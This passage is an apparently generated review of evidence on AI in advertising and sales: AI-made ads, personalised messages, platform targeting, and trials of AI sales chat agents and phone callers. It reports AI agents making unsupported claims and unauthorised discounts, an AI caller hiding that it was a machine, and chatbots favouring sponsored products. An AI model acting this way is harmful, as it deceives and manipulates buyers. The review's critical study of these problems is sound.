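| Ipsos | Unedited videos from untuned models | Large brands' video ads | Panel memory and attitudes | Human 14% and 17% higher |

One possible explanation is that the competing ads in the click studies reached different people, because the platforms' software chose the audience, as it did in Ju and Aral's trial on X. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) notes that the software can show even ads within one campaign to different people.

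Suppose people playing mobile games click on 2% of ads and people reading the news click on 0.5%, whichever ad they see. If a platform shows 60% of an AI ad's views to gamers, the ad's click-through rate will be 1.4%. If it shows 40% of a human ad's views to gamers, that ad's rate will be 1.1%. The AI ad will appear 27% better, although both are equally persuasive.

Exner and colleagues argue that advertisers care about the combined effect of the picture and the platform's delivery. That is reasonable for a shop that will keep using the same platform, but the combined effect doesn't show which picture people prefer. The researchers found similar results in the first few days of a campaign, when Taboola's software had little data on each ad. They treat AI and human pictures as having received equal numbers of views, but AI pictures received an estimated 27% fewer, a difference that narrowly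 missed statistical significance. Delivery could therefore have affected the comparison in either direction.

The difference between clicks and brand measures probably matters too. People may click on a bright picture and soon forget the brand, or remember a touching story about a dog without clicking. But using a panel instead of counting clicks cannot by itself explain Ipsos's result, because other panels have favoured AI ads. Heitmann and colleagues' panel preferred them, and so did the raters in *The Power of Generative Marketing*, by Hartmann, Exner and Domdey. According to the Technical University of Munich's summary of that study, AI pictures did better in over 250,000 human ratings and also improved click-through rates in a live test.

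Video is a more plausible reason because, unlike a still picture, it has to keep faces, objects and movements consistent and tell a story in the right order. The failed attempts that Ipsos shows include distorted bodies and people eating awkwardly. AI video can still attract clicks. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes a study of 21,000 consumers in which personalised AI videos had higher click-through rates than both still ads and generic videos. But the gain may have come from the personalisation, and the result does not show how AI video compares with professional human work.

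The quality of the human-made ads probably explains another part of the split. Ipsos used ads from large brands, while Taboola's human-made pictures came from advertisers of many sizes. In Exner and colleagues' data, smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI pictures. Companies that depend on cheap ad clicks to bring people to pages full of other ads did worse with AI pictures than with their own. They had probably spent years learning which pictures work.

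The ads also differed in how much human choice or customer data went into them. Taboola's advertisers picked from several AI pictures, and Daviet and Nishimura's system went through nine rounds of live testing. Ipsos tested whether general-purpose models could replace a whole creative team without learning from any audience. A company that had the same models make 50 videos, tested them on viewers and ran only the best might get a much better result, but it would have to pay for the testing.

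## Personalised messages and automated ad targeting

An advertiser can use a language model to write a version of an ad for a particular person, and a platform's AI software to pick the people most likely to respond to an ad. The online retailer's 2.7 million AI-written push messages combined both methods, but other trials have tested each separately.

### Messages written for a personality

The surveys in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) prompted much of the later work. In them, 1,788 people judged messages by GPT-3 and ChatGPT and took a personality test. The models wrote the messages from short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Extraverts, for example, tended to prefer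 the ad for extraverts.

Most of these tests compared a message that suited the reader with one meant for somebody else. An extravert may prefer the extravert's ad only because the introvert's ad is off-putting, in which case an ordinary ad would do just as well. The last study addressed this problem by showing everyone generic ads as well as ads that ChatGPT had personalised. It had 297 participants, and each person's ads were based on their most pronounced trait. In a comparison of the first ad each person saw, those who got a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who got a generic one, and would have paid $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was statistically significant.

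Nobody in these studies spent any money, and Matz and colleagues generally found weaker effects on what people said they would pay than on how persuasive they found a message. The researchers also knew each person's traits from a questionnaire, whereas a shop would have to guess them from browsing or purchases. Personalising by age, gender and similar facts is easier, but *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that it did not make political messages more persuasive, though the study tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

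*LLM-Generated Ads* compares personality-based ads written by GPT-3.5 with ads written by people. Each ad was a single line about an invented phone, aimed at readers high in either openness (an interest in new ideas) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). When 400 Americans chose their favourite from two AI lines and two human ones, they picked an AI line 51.1% of the time.

That near tie reflects the lines' popularity with everyone, regardless of personality, so it provides little evidence about matching. It also combines two opposite results. The human line for openness beat the AI one by 31.8% to 26.2%, while the AI line for neuroticism beat the human one by 24.9% to 17.0%.

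A separate task tested whether ads matched to a personality trait appeal more to people with that trait. People high in openness rated the AI-written ad for openness 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. People high in openness may just like new phones more, and the task had no generic ad to rule this out. Ads aimed at neuroticism did no better with their intended audience than with others, whether a person or a model wrote them.

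The second experiment used four general appeals instead of personality. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote the text, Midjourney made the pictures, and a researcher with no training in advertising picked the AI ads to test. Of 800 participants, 59.1% preferred the AI ad and 40.9% the human one. The AI ads did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and to what other people buy (62.5%). They had no clear lead when the ad stressed that time or stock was running out (51.5%).

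These results don't show that general appeals work better than personalisation, because the second experiment also used much newer models and complete ads with pictures. It tested only one pair of ads for each appeal, so a single better human ad could have changed the result noticeably. In both experiments, people chose ads in a survey and didn't have to buy anything.

### Personalised ads on Meta's platforms

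El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a 2026 conference paper, took personalised ads out of surveys and ran them on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote 780 ads for articles in *The Guardian*. GPT-4o scored them, and the researchers ran the best ads for one travel article. They used three kinds of personalisation:

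- Linguistic: the ad adopts a tone that suits the group or addresses it directly.
- Conceptual: the ad adds a theme from outside the article, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- Contextual: the ad stresses parts of the article that the group may like, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men.

The researchers ran a separate test for each of four groups. Each test compared the three personalised versions with a general text and with the picture alone. Every version had a budget of €20 a day for three days. The table shows the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved or otherwise interacted with the ad.

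| Group | Picture only | General text | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that personalisation did not consistently raise engagement. Their statistical model compares each text with the picture alone, and none of the three strategies had a significant overall effect. Linguistic personalisation did significantly worse among older adults than the model would otherwise predict. In the table, it scored five points lower than the general text in that group and the same as the picture alone.

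An advertiser would probably care more about the comparison with the general text. Averaged over all four groups, about 22.0% of people engaged with a personalised version and 20.6% with the general one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of personalisation runs from a decrease of roughly 0.5 percentage points to an increase of 3. The trial found no reliable benefit from personalisation, but it was too small to rule out a relative gain like AdLlama's 6.7%. About 20.6% of people also engaged with the picture alone, so adding a general text made no overall difference.

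Meta often charged less per interaction for personalised ads than for the general text. Among young adults, the linguistic version cost 10 cents and the general text 13 cents. The conceptual version also cost a cent less than the general text for men (11 cents against 12) and for older adults (14 against 15). But some personalised versions cost more than the general text, including the linguistic one for men, at 14 cents. El Fraihi and colleagues interpret the lower costs as a sign that Meta's system favours personalised text even when people do not respond to it more. That conclusion is tentative, because the gaps were only one to three cents and the study involved only one article.

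The researchers also showed the ads to 800 people in surveys. Men, women and young adults most often picked the general text as the most appealing, but it had the lowest engagement of any version among women and young adults on Meta's platforms. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the linguistic version, which did poorly with their age group.

The survey result is less one-sided than it sounds, because people who preferred a personalised ad had three to choose from. Among women, 41.8% chose the general text and 50.7% chose one of the personalised versions. Even so, the survey would have been a poor guide to which ad to run.

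### Videos that greet customers by name

Personalisation based on past purchases had a clearer effect in a trial on WhatsApp. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products and randomly assigned 21,328 of its customers to one of three ads. The first was a video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted the customer by name and mentioned a suitable product. The second was a personalised picture with text, the usual format for marketing on WhatsApp. The third was a video that was the same for everyone.

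The personalised video's click-through rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised picture's and 6.5 points higher than the general video's, so the general video beat the personalised picture by about 2.9 points. Video and personalisation both seem to have helped, and most of the gain came from combining them.

The AI did less in this trial than in the others. The retailer's marketing staff decided what the messages would say, and the software turned 10 to 15 minutes of footage into thousands of videos with matching speech and lip movements. The trial shows that personalised videos can attract clicks, but it does not test whether a language model can work out what to say to each customer.

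MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) puts the cost of hiring a celebrity and building the digital copy at about $120,000. Making 100,000 personalised videos brings the total to $220,000, compared with $12 million if people made them. Few companies would consider spending $12 million, so a general video is a more realistic alternative. If it needs the same $120,000 recording, personalising it costs an extra $1 per customer. A gain of 6.5 clicks per 100 customers then costs about $15 per extra click, which is a lot for a shop selling low-priced products such as washing-up liquid.

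Each customer saw only one ad, so curiosity about a talking video may explain some of the clicks. Repeated use could also annoy people. Zaino cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that almost half of customers find personalised messages irrelevant or intrusive.

### How a platform chooses who sees an ad

Like a search engine, Meta does not simply show the ad with the highest bid. According to El Fraihi and colleagues, it also considers how likely the person is to respond and the quality of the ad. Leaving quality aside, a simplified version of the calculation is:

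value of showing the ad = bid for a response × predicted probability of a response

Suppose the lamp shop will pay $20 for a sale and the software estimates a 0.3% chance that Ana will buy. Showing her the ad is worth 6 cents. A game company will pay $2 for a download, and the software estimates a 2% chance that Ana will download the game, so showing her that ad is worth 4 cents, and she sees the lamp ad instead. The prediction matters as much as the bid, so a better prediction model can raise sales without any change to the ads.

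When language models write ads, they affect who sees them, because automated targeting depends partly on the text. El Fraihi and colleagues tested this by rerunning their ads without choosing an audience. With the picture alone, 62.7% of the people Meta reached were men. Adding text in a style aimed at women lowered that share to 54.4%. Contextual text for young adults raised their share of the people reached from 41% to 49%.

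Text aimed at older adults reduced their share of the audience, from 14% with the picture alone to about 8% when the text addressed them directly or added themes for their age group. Meta's software may have predicted that fewer people would be interested in ads with such text. A shop that relies on wording alone to reach pensioners could therefore reach fewer of them.

Platforms also build prediction models on the scale of large language models. Meta says its Adaptive Ranking Model, for example, has around a trillion parameters. The model uses a long record of a person's behaviour to predict how they will respond to each possible ad, and it must do so in about a tenth of a second. It does not generate text. It analyses the person's history once and reuses the result for all the ads, whereas older systems analysed every pairing of a person and an ad separately. Reusing the result makes such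 a large model practical to run.

Meta launched the model on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025 and reports a 3% rise in conversions and a 5% rise in click-through rate "for targeted users", but gives no confidence intervals. If the number of ads shown stayed the same, each click became about 2% less likely to lead to a conversion. PPC Land (2026) reports that improvements to GEM, another of Meta's ranking models, brought similar gains of 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1% more conversions on Instagram. Gains this small still matter to Meta, which earns $196 billion a year from advertising.

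### A likely buyer may not need the ad

An ad campaign can record more conversions without bringing the advertiser more sales. Suppose people like Ana have a 5% chance of buying a lamp this week if they see the ad and a 4.9% chance if they don't. For people like Ben, the chances are 1% and 0.2%. Software that looks for likely buyers will choose Ana. If the shop reaches 1,000 people like her, the platform can report 50 sales, only one of which the ad caused. If it reaches 1,000 people like Ben, the platform can report 10 sales, eight of which the ad caused.

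Advertisers would not see the mistake in the platform's usual reports. In their Meta experiments, Gordon and colleagues found that conversions credited to the last click explained only 19% of the variation in campaigns' extra conversions per dollar, while a model trained on the results of past experiments explained 88%.

### Tests of automated campaigns

In Meta's Advantage+ sales campaigns, Meta's software manages the budget, chooses the audience and tests the ads. The best available evidence on their incremental effect comes from *The Meta Report* (2025) by Haus, a company that sells incrementality tests. The report covers 640 experiments on Meta ads since the start of 2024, some of which compared Advantage+ directly with manually managed campaigns. According to AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)*, Haus's main method is to switch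 ads off in some regions and compare total sales there with sales elsewhere.

By Meta's own figures, Advantage+ earned 2.4% more revenue per advertising dollar than manual campaigns. In the direct comparisons, it earned 12% less incremental revenue per dollar on average, and manual campaigns outperformed it for 58% of brands. Advantage+ also spent 18% less per day than manual campaigns. Since the first dollars of a budget usually bring the best returns, the gap might be wider at equal spending.

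Advantage+ was 9% ahead of manual campaigns halfway through the average test, level by the end, and behind once Haus included sales from the following days. This is consistent with the software finding people who were about to buy anyway and getting them to buy sooner. Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, suggested to AdExchanger that it may be "too good" at finding buyers. But new customers accounted for 70% of its effect, compared with 65% for manual campaigns, so it was not just finding existing customers.

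The 58% is close to an even split. Haus does not give the number of direct comparisons, but if there were 50, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The brands were large, spending an average of $14 million a year on Meta ads, and the tests came before recent changes to Meta's software.

One of those changes, a setting called Incremental Attribution, addresses the problem of Ana and Ben. With it, Meta's software looks for sales that the ad is likely to have caused. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) compares the incremental return per dollar under this setting and the standard one. In tests from July 2024 to June 2025, the return under the new setting was 0.80 times as high. In the following year it was 1.26 times as high, with an 80% interval from 1.11 to 1.43. A 95% interval would run from about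 1.04 to 1.53.

Some of this improvement comes from a change in which brands ran the tests. Brands that sell only directly to customers gained most from the new setting (1.38 times the standard return), and they made up far more of the second year's tests. Brands that also sell through shops or other websites got about the same return as with the standard setting (1.02). With the first year's mix of brands, the second year's overall figure would have been about 1.1. Both groups improved, from 0.94 and 0.76 respectively, so the setting has probably become better, though Haus describes the reversal as still developing.

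The evidence on Google's equivalent, Performance Max, is thinner. This tool spreads one budget across Google's search results and other ad spaces, and gives advertisers little control over where their ads appear. Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* describes a regional test in which Caraway, a kitchenware company, compared campaigns that included people already searching for its name with campaigns that left them out. The campaigns that included them brought in 1.95 times as much revenue overall, and 1.75 times as much from new customers. Google's own figures overstated the results of the better campaign by 33%.

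Caraway is a single company, and PPC Land reports that Haus found mixed results when it combined tests by several customers. These tests also compare two ways of setting up Performance Max, so they cannot show whether Performance Max sells more than campaigns managed by hand. Google's *About Performance Max experiments* describes a tool that lets advertisers simulate moving an existing campaign's budget into Performance Max. Given the 33% overstatement at Caraway, an advertiser using this tool has good reason to check total sales as well as the conversions Google reports.

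## A sales agent tested on 100 websites

Once an ad has brought someone to a website, a sales agent can answer their questions and try to make the sale. Companies were automating sales conversations well before ChatGPT. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a loan renewal offer by phone from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not say it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

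Those calls were short and tightly scripted. In 2026, Tannenbaum gave Javo the harder task of holding open-ended text chats about sofas, hotel rooms and language courses, in which the agent told every visitor at the start that it was an AI.

### How Javo learned to sell

Javo began as Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Tannenbaum trained it further on 4.6 million conversations in which a customer wanted to buy something, book something or choose a provider.

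In the first stage of training, Javo learned to produce the seller's next message from the conversation so far. The second stage used 190,000 pairs of seller messages, each pair taken from similar points in different conversations. One message had come just before progress, such as a booking, and the other just before the customer stalled or left. Suppose two customers say that a $50 lamp is too expensive. One seller asks what the lamp is for, and the customer orders it. The other lists the lamp's features, and the customer leaves. Training makes replies like the first seller's more likely, without the separate reward model that Meta used for AdLlama.

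The first customer may have been keener to buy. Matching the conversations reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Only 17.4% of the conversations, about 800,000, had a known outcome, so many of the pairs are probably based on what customers wrote rather than what they bought.

Another 34,000 examples taught Javo to follow the shop's rules. It should not invent discounts or product claims, and it should pass a customer to a person on request. The training took about three days on 32 chips, or 2,240 hours of chip time. A competitor could easily rent that much computing power but would struggle to copy the training conversations.

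### The same chat window for two models

The trial ran from 1 May to 30 September 2026 on 60 online shops, 25 travel sites and 15 service sites, such as language schools and financial advisers. Many came from Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies, and he favoured businesses whose customers ask a lot of questions before buying. A shop whose customers ask few questions, such as one selling phone chargers, would probably benefit less.

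Software assigned each visitor to a group at random and kept them there on later visits:

| | No agent | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Human chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 sites without staffed chat | 20% | 40% | 40% | – |
| 20 sites with staffed chat | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Total visitors (14.8 million) | 2.6 million | 5.6 million | 5.7 million | 0.9 million |

Javo and GPT-5.2 used the same chat window and the same greeting, which popped up once on product pages after 25 seconds. Both could look up prices and stock, put items in the basket and start a booking. The same filter checked the prices and discounts they quoted before the customer saw them.

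GPT-5.2 also received written advice from an independent sales trainer, who spent 14 hours on it, the same time Tannenbaum's side spent on Javo's instructions. This makes the comparison fairer than most tests of a specialised model against a general-purpose one, because any difference between the two agents should come from the models themselves.

### The results

Engaged visitors, in this table, are those who sent at least one message.

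| Javo compared with | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| No agent | Conversion rate, all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversion rate, engaged visitors | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Human staff | Conversion rate, engaged visitors | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

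Most of the gain over no agent came from additional buyers, as it did with the online retailer's chatbot. The 10.0% is an average, and results varied by site. For a new site similar to these, Tannenbaum predicts a gain between 2.3% and 17.7%.

Even a 2.3% rise in revenue, the low end of the range, could cover the cost of the chats. If the lamp shop earns $1.50 per visitor, 10,000 visitors bring in $15,000, and the rise adds $345. About 807 of those visitors would write to Javo, which at 6 cents a conversation comes to $48. But the 6 cents covers only computing and monitoring. The shop would also have to pay for the extra lamps and any fee Javo's maker charges.

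### Asking before recommending

A language model labelled what each seller did in the chats. People labelled 600 of the chats as a check, and the two sets of labels agreed fairly well.

| Share of engaged conversations | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied a recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
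| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |

Javo behaved much more like the staff than like GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was instructed to do all of these things. Training on conversations seems to have produced behaviours that instructions alone did not.

It is less clear that the behaviours produced the sales. A customer who is keen to buy answers questions, stays longer and gives the seller more chances to propose a next step, so chats that were going to end in a sale anyway would contain more of every behaviour in the table. The trial randomised only the models, so it does not show which behaviours mattered.

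### Returns, complaints and false claims

An agent could also raise sales by pressuring or misleading people. With Javo, customers returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% on sites with no agent. They cancelled 11.9% of bookings, compared with 12.2%, and made 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors, compared with 0.20. None of these figures suggests a problem, but they have no confidence intervals. The return data may also have been incomplete, because the plan counted refunds up to 30 October and the paper came out that same month.

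Human auditors also read 2,000 of Javo's conversations and 2,000 of GPT-5.2's. They found unsupported claims about products or policies in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. With a typical four agent messages per chat, about a dozen messages in Javo's sample contained such claims. The same rate across all 452,000 of its conversations would produce roughly 2,700 such messages.

GPT-5.2 made three offers that the shops had not authorised, and Javo made none. Unauthorised discounts also led to pauses on two sites, for five days in total. Pressure tactics, such as inventing a shortage, appeared in no more than 0.05% of either agent's messages.

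### The revenue figures do not fit together

Tannenbaum, whose company sells Javo, does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed. One of the published figures is inconsistent with the others.

The two agents looked identical until a visitor wrote something, so any difference in revenue between them had to come from engaged visitors. In planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 8% of visitors would write a message, that 8% of those would buy, and that 2.2% of all visitors would buy. Engaged buyers would then be 0.64% of all visitors, or 29% of all buyers. A 21.6% rise among 29% of buyers is worth about 6% overall:

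0.08 × 0.08 ÷ 0.022 × 21.6% ≈ 6.3%

The reported gain in revenue per visitor is 16.9%. Even the lower end of its interval, 11.2%, is well above both 6% and the 1% to 4% that Tannenbaum had expected.

Larger orders or repeat purchases could explain the gap if Javo's engaged buyers each spent about 30% more than GPT-5.2's. The plan included average order value, which would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it. Engaged visitors may instead account for much more revenue than the plan assumed. To explain the whole gap, though, they would have to bring in 78% of revenue, which is hard to believe when they make up only 8% of visitors. The mix of sites may also contribute, because the conversion figure covers all 100 sites and the revenue figure should cover only the 85 that sell online.

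GPT-5.2 also appears to have done worse than no agent, because sites earned 16.9% more with Javo than with GPT-5.2, but only 10% more with Javo than with no agent. If a site earns $100 with no agent, it would earn $110 with Javo and about $94 ($110 ÷ 1.169) with GPT-5.2, a loss of 6%. This could be due to chance, since treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough interval from a 12% loss to a very small gain. The loss could also be real, if GPT-5.2's answers talked some people out of buying. Annoyance at the pop-up can't explain it alone, because Javo's visitors saw the pop-up too.

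The paper doesn't directly compare GPT-5.2 with having no agent, though the trial collected the data to do so. That comparison may be the most useful one for a shop owner, since a general-purpose model is the obvious alternative to buying Javo.

Both problems disappear if Javo's true lead over GPT-5.2 in revenue was about 6%. GPT-5.2 would then have earned about 3.5% more than no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.063), which is plausible. The 16.9% figure is therefore most likely a mistake, although only the missing order values could confirm this.

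The paper also has smaller errors. It lists 8.2 million visitors for both the revenue result on 85 sites and the conversion result on 100 sites, though the figure for the 85 sites should be lower. It also gives two versions of the 10.0% gain, one averaged across sites and one that gives busy sites more weight. The two results and their intervals match to the decimal place, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

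The 10.0% increase in total sales is high but possible. If engaged visitors account for 29% of sales, their spending must have risen by about a third to produce it. That is twice the 16.3% gain from the chatbot that Fang and colleagues studied.

### Did Javo match human staff?

On the 20 sites with staffed chat, Tannenbaum compared Javo with 59 employees working their normal shifts, half of whom had been in the job for more than two years. Among engaged visitors, 11.26% bought after chatting with Javo and 11.20% after chatting with a person. Customers rated the two almost equally, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5.

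To claim that Javo matched the staff, Tannenbaum had to rule out a shortfall larger than a chosen margin. The plan sets the margin at 10%, but the results use 7%. He may have tightened it later, or one of the numbers may be left over from an earlier draft. The list of changes to the plan doesn't include a new margin. The result meets either margin, because the interval goes down only to −5.0%.

The bigger difficulty is that more people wrote to Javo than to the staff. Suppose Javo and the staff each get 10,000 visitors. At the reported rates, 807 write to Javo and 91 of them buy, while 580 write to a person and 65 of them buy. A fair comparison would include only the 580 who would write in both cases. Javo's conversion rate among them could be anywhere from zero, if all 91 buyers were among the extra 227 people who wrote to Javo, to 15.7%, if none were.

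The truth is presumably somewhere near the middle, but the data on engaged visitors alone aren't enough to tell where. (The figure of 807 is also based on the assumption that Javo drew as many messages on these 20 sites as it did across all 100.) Tannenbaum promised to calculate limits of this kind and to compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they wrote, but the paper includes neither calculation. The comparison would answer the question properly.

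The difference in cost is too large for these doubts to matter. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo, $0.14 with GPT-5.2 and $3.40 with a person. For each engaged visitor who bought, the shop spent about $0.53 on Javo's chats and about $30 on staff. The $3.40 figure is the full hourly cost of employing someone divided by the number of chats they handled in that hour, so a quiet shift raises the cost per chat. Even if staff could handle three times as many chats, each would cost over a dollar.

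### Does disclosure still cost sales?

Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The negative effect was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

Javo matched staff while announcing itself as an AI, which would have been very unlikely if the 79.7% penalty applied everywhere. Javo's circumstances were probably more favorable, because its customers started the conversation themselves, by text, and by 2026 most of them had presumably talked to a chatbot before. But every visitor saw the disclosure, so the trial cannot measure its effect on sales, and Javo might have sold more without it.

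Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller penalty in a trial with 11,000 truck drivers in China. Drivers' response rate fell by about 11% when a voice chatbot offering freight jobs disclosed that it was a chatbot. Unlike someone receiving an unwanted sales call, a driver who needs work has a good reason to listen to a machine.

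Even a small penalty gives companies a reason not to disclose that they use AI. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a call about property to a radio host in Brisbane from an AI voice that called itself Daniel. She took several minutes to realise that it was not a person. Researchers at the University of Cologne planned a trial, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), to test whether a different opening sentence keeps people engaged in fully automated calls.

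### Should an assistant try to close the sale?

Tannenbaum (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that a general-purpose assistant should not behave like Javo. Someone who asks ChatGPT which laptop to buy wants help comparing them, and may be best off buying none. A shop's own agent has a different job, which includes leading suitable customers towards a purchase. On this view, an assistant's reluctance to close a sale protects the buyer, and shops that want a seller should use a separate agent that discloses whom it works for.

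The argument is sensible, but the evidence adds little to it. Tannenbaum searched ChatGPT's first replies to 279 requests for advice from 2023 to 2025. About 23% contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option", and none contained one such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". But ChatGPT was not working for a shop in these conversations and usually had no access to a cart. A knowledgeable friend giving advice wouldn't use those sales phrases either. Some of the 279 requests may not have concerned buying, because the search also matched requests to recommend "a" something, such as a film. In a stricter set of 56 requests that clearly concerned buying, the replies again contained none of the sales phrases.

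In a newer set of answers, from GPT-5.4, the count depended heavily on the question. The model used purchase phrases in 9.5% of its answers to prompts that already contained words such as "buy" or "book", and never in answers to prompts that asked for a recommendation. Part of that difference may come from the model repeating the user's words. The prompts also came from a service that tracks how brands appear in AI models' answers, not from ordinary shoppers.

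The paper's only experiment gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, five invented shopping problems. The model answered each one twice, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases, and the assistant did so in two. Each version clearly chose the right product in three cases. Even if one version had done better in all five pairs, that result would have had a 6% probability of arising by chance, so the experiment could not have produced a statistically significant result.

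The test's individual cases are more useful than its totals. When one buyer needed an office but might outgrow it after six months, the sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the rent was lower. In four of the five cases, the sales version promised something it had no means of doing, such as shipping a cable or holding a venue. The assistant did this in two. These cases illustrate how an instruction to sell can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

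The paper doesn't measure whether buyers were better off with the more cautious assistant. "Can't" is also too strong, because GPT-5.2 proposed a concrete next step in 68% of its chats in the Javo trial, where it was deployed for a shop and instructed to sell.

In the paper, Tannenbaum describes a company database with 725,219 conversations in its main table, the latest from July 2025, and 139,351 in a second table. But Javo's 4.6 million training conversations supposedly run to March 2026. The company may store those conversations elsewhere, but neither paper explains the difference.

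### Phone calls and livestreams

Trials in which AI sellers speak give less encouraging results than Javo's text chats. Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) built a Thai-speaking agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, described in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*. They analysed recordings of a company's best telephone sellers and used what they found to write long instructions for the agent. Seven experienced evaluators then scored calls without knowing whether the seller was a person or the AI.

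The agent introduced itself and explained the product about as well as the human sellers did. It was worse at handling objections and steering towards a sale, partly because its instructions did not make it clear that the goal was to book an appointment, and stressed politeness so much that it kept giving way to the customer. Clearer instructions and a little extra training raised its scores for objections and sales drive by roughly 20%, though it still trailed slightly in the hardest scenario. Reluctance to sell therefore seems partly fixable by instruction. However, the customers were following scripts, and the researchers work for a company that develops such agents.

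Online shops in China also use digital presenters to sell products in live video. UBC's *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025) describes a fashion retailer where human presenters raised sales significantly and digital ones barely did better than no presenter. At a second shop, a grocer, letting the digital presenter answer viewers' questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. Only the version that answered questions sold as much as human presenters. Revenue rose far more than the number of products sold, so either people bought much more expensive groceries or a few large orders influenced the result. Still, the finding fits the results of the online retailer's chatbot trial.

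In *Emotion vs. information*, Jing, Xu and colleagues describe a randomised trial at a large securities company. They report that the AI caller's command of information could make potential customers more interested, but its lack of empathy could put them off.

Empathy, or at least a sense of obligation, may matter more when the caller wants something unwelcome. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on loans from a Chinese lender. The company randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had collected less than the human callers, with a gap equal to 12% of the overdue balance. Human callers then took over from the AI and closed most of the gap, but a difference of almost 1% remained a year later, and the borrowers the AI had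 called first were more likely to miss later payments.

In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay than to promise a human caller, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. People may not feel bound by a promise to a machine. The AI callers dated from around 2021, and a current model would probably hold a better conversation, but that might not make people feel any obligation to it.

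This trial also shows why cost comparisons should account for results. The AI's calls saved wages, but when Choi and colleagues subtracted wages from the money collected, human callers still netted more except on small debts.

Centerfield's *How Agentic AI Expands Access, Coverage, and Conversion* reports that its AI agents meet that condition. Centerfield, a marketing company that sells such services, compared AI and human handling of 72,767 calls about car insurance in May and June 2026. It found that similar shares of calls led to transfers and sales, and that AI handling cost about 83% less per call. It does not publish the shares or say whether it assigned callers at random. If the AI got the simpler calls, equal results would mean it did worse. The AI agents also mainly collected details and passed callers to someone else, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether they could have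 persuaded a hesitant customer themselves.

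## A shopping chatbot against paid search placement

Javo was used to sell for the shop whose website it appeared on. A chatbot that recommends products from many companies can earn money by favouring the ones that pay. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much this changes people's choices and compared the effect with that of paid placement in search results.

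The researchers ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Some used an ordinary search page. The others told a chatbot what they liked, and it showed them five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2.

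Software marked one in five of the books on display as sponsored, at random. Only one group of participants knew about this.

| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Top of each results page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 11.7% |
| Chat, placement | First of the five, with the usual description | 26.8% | 30.3% | 10.7% |
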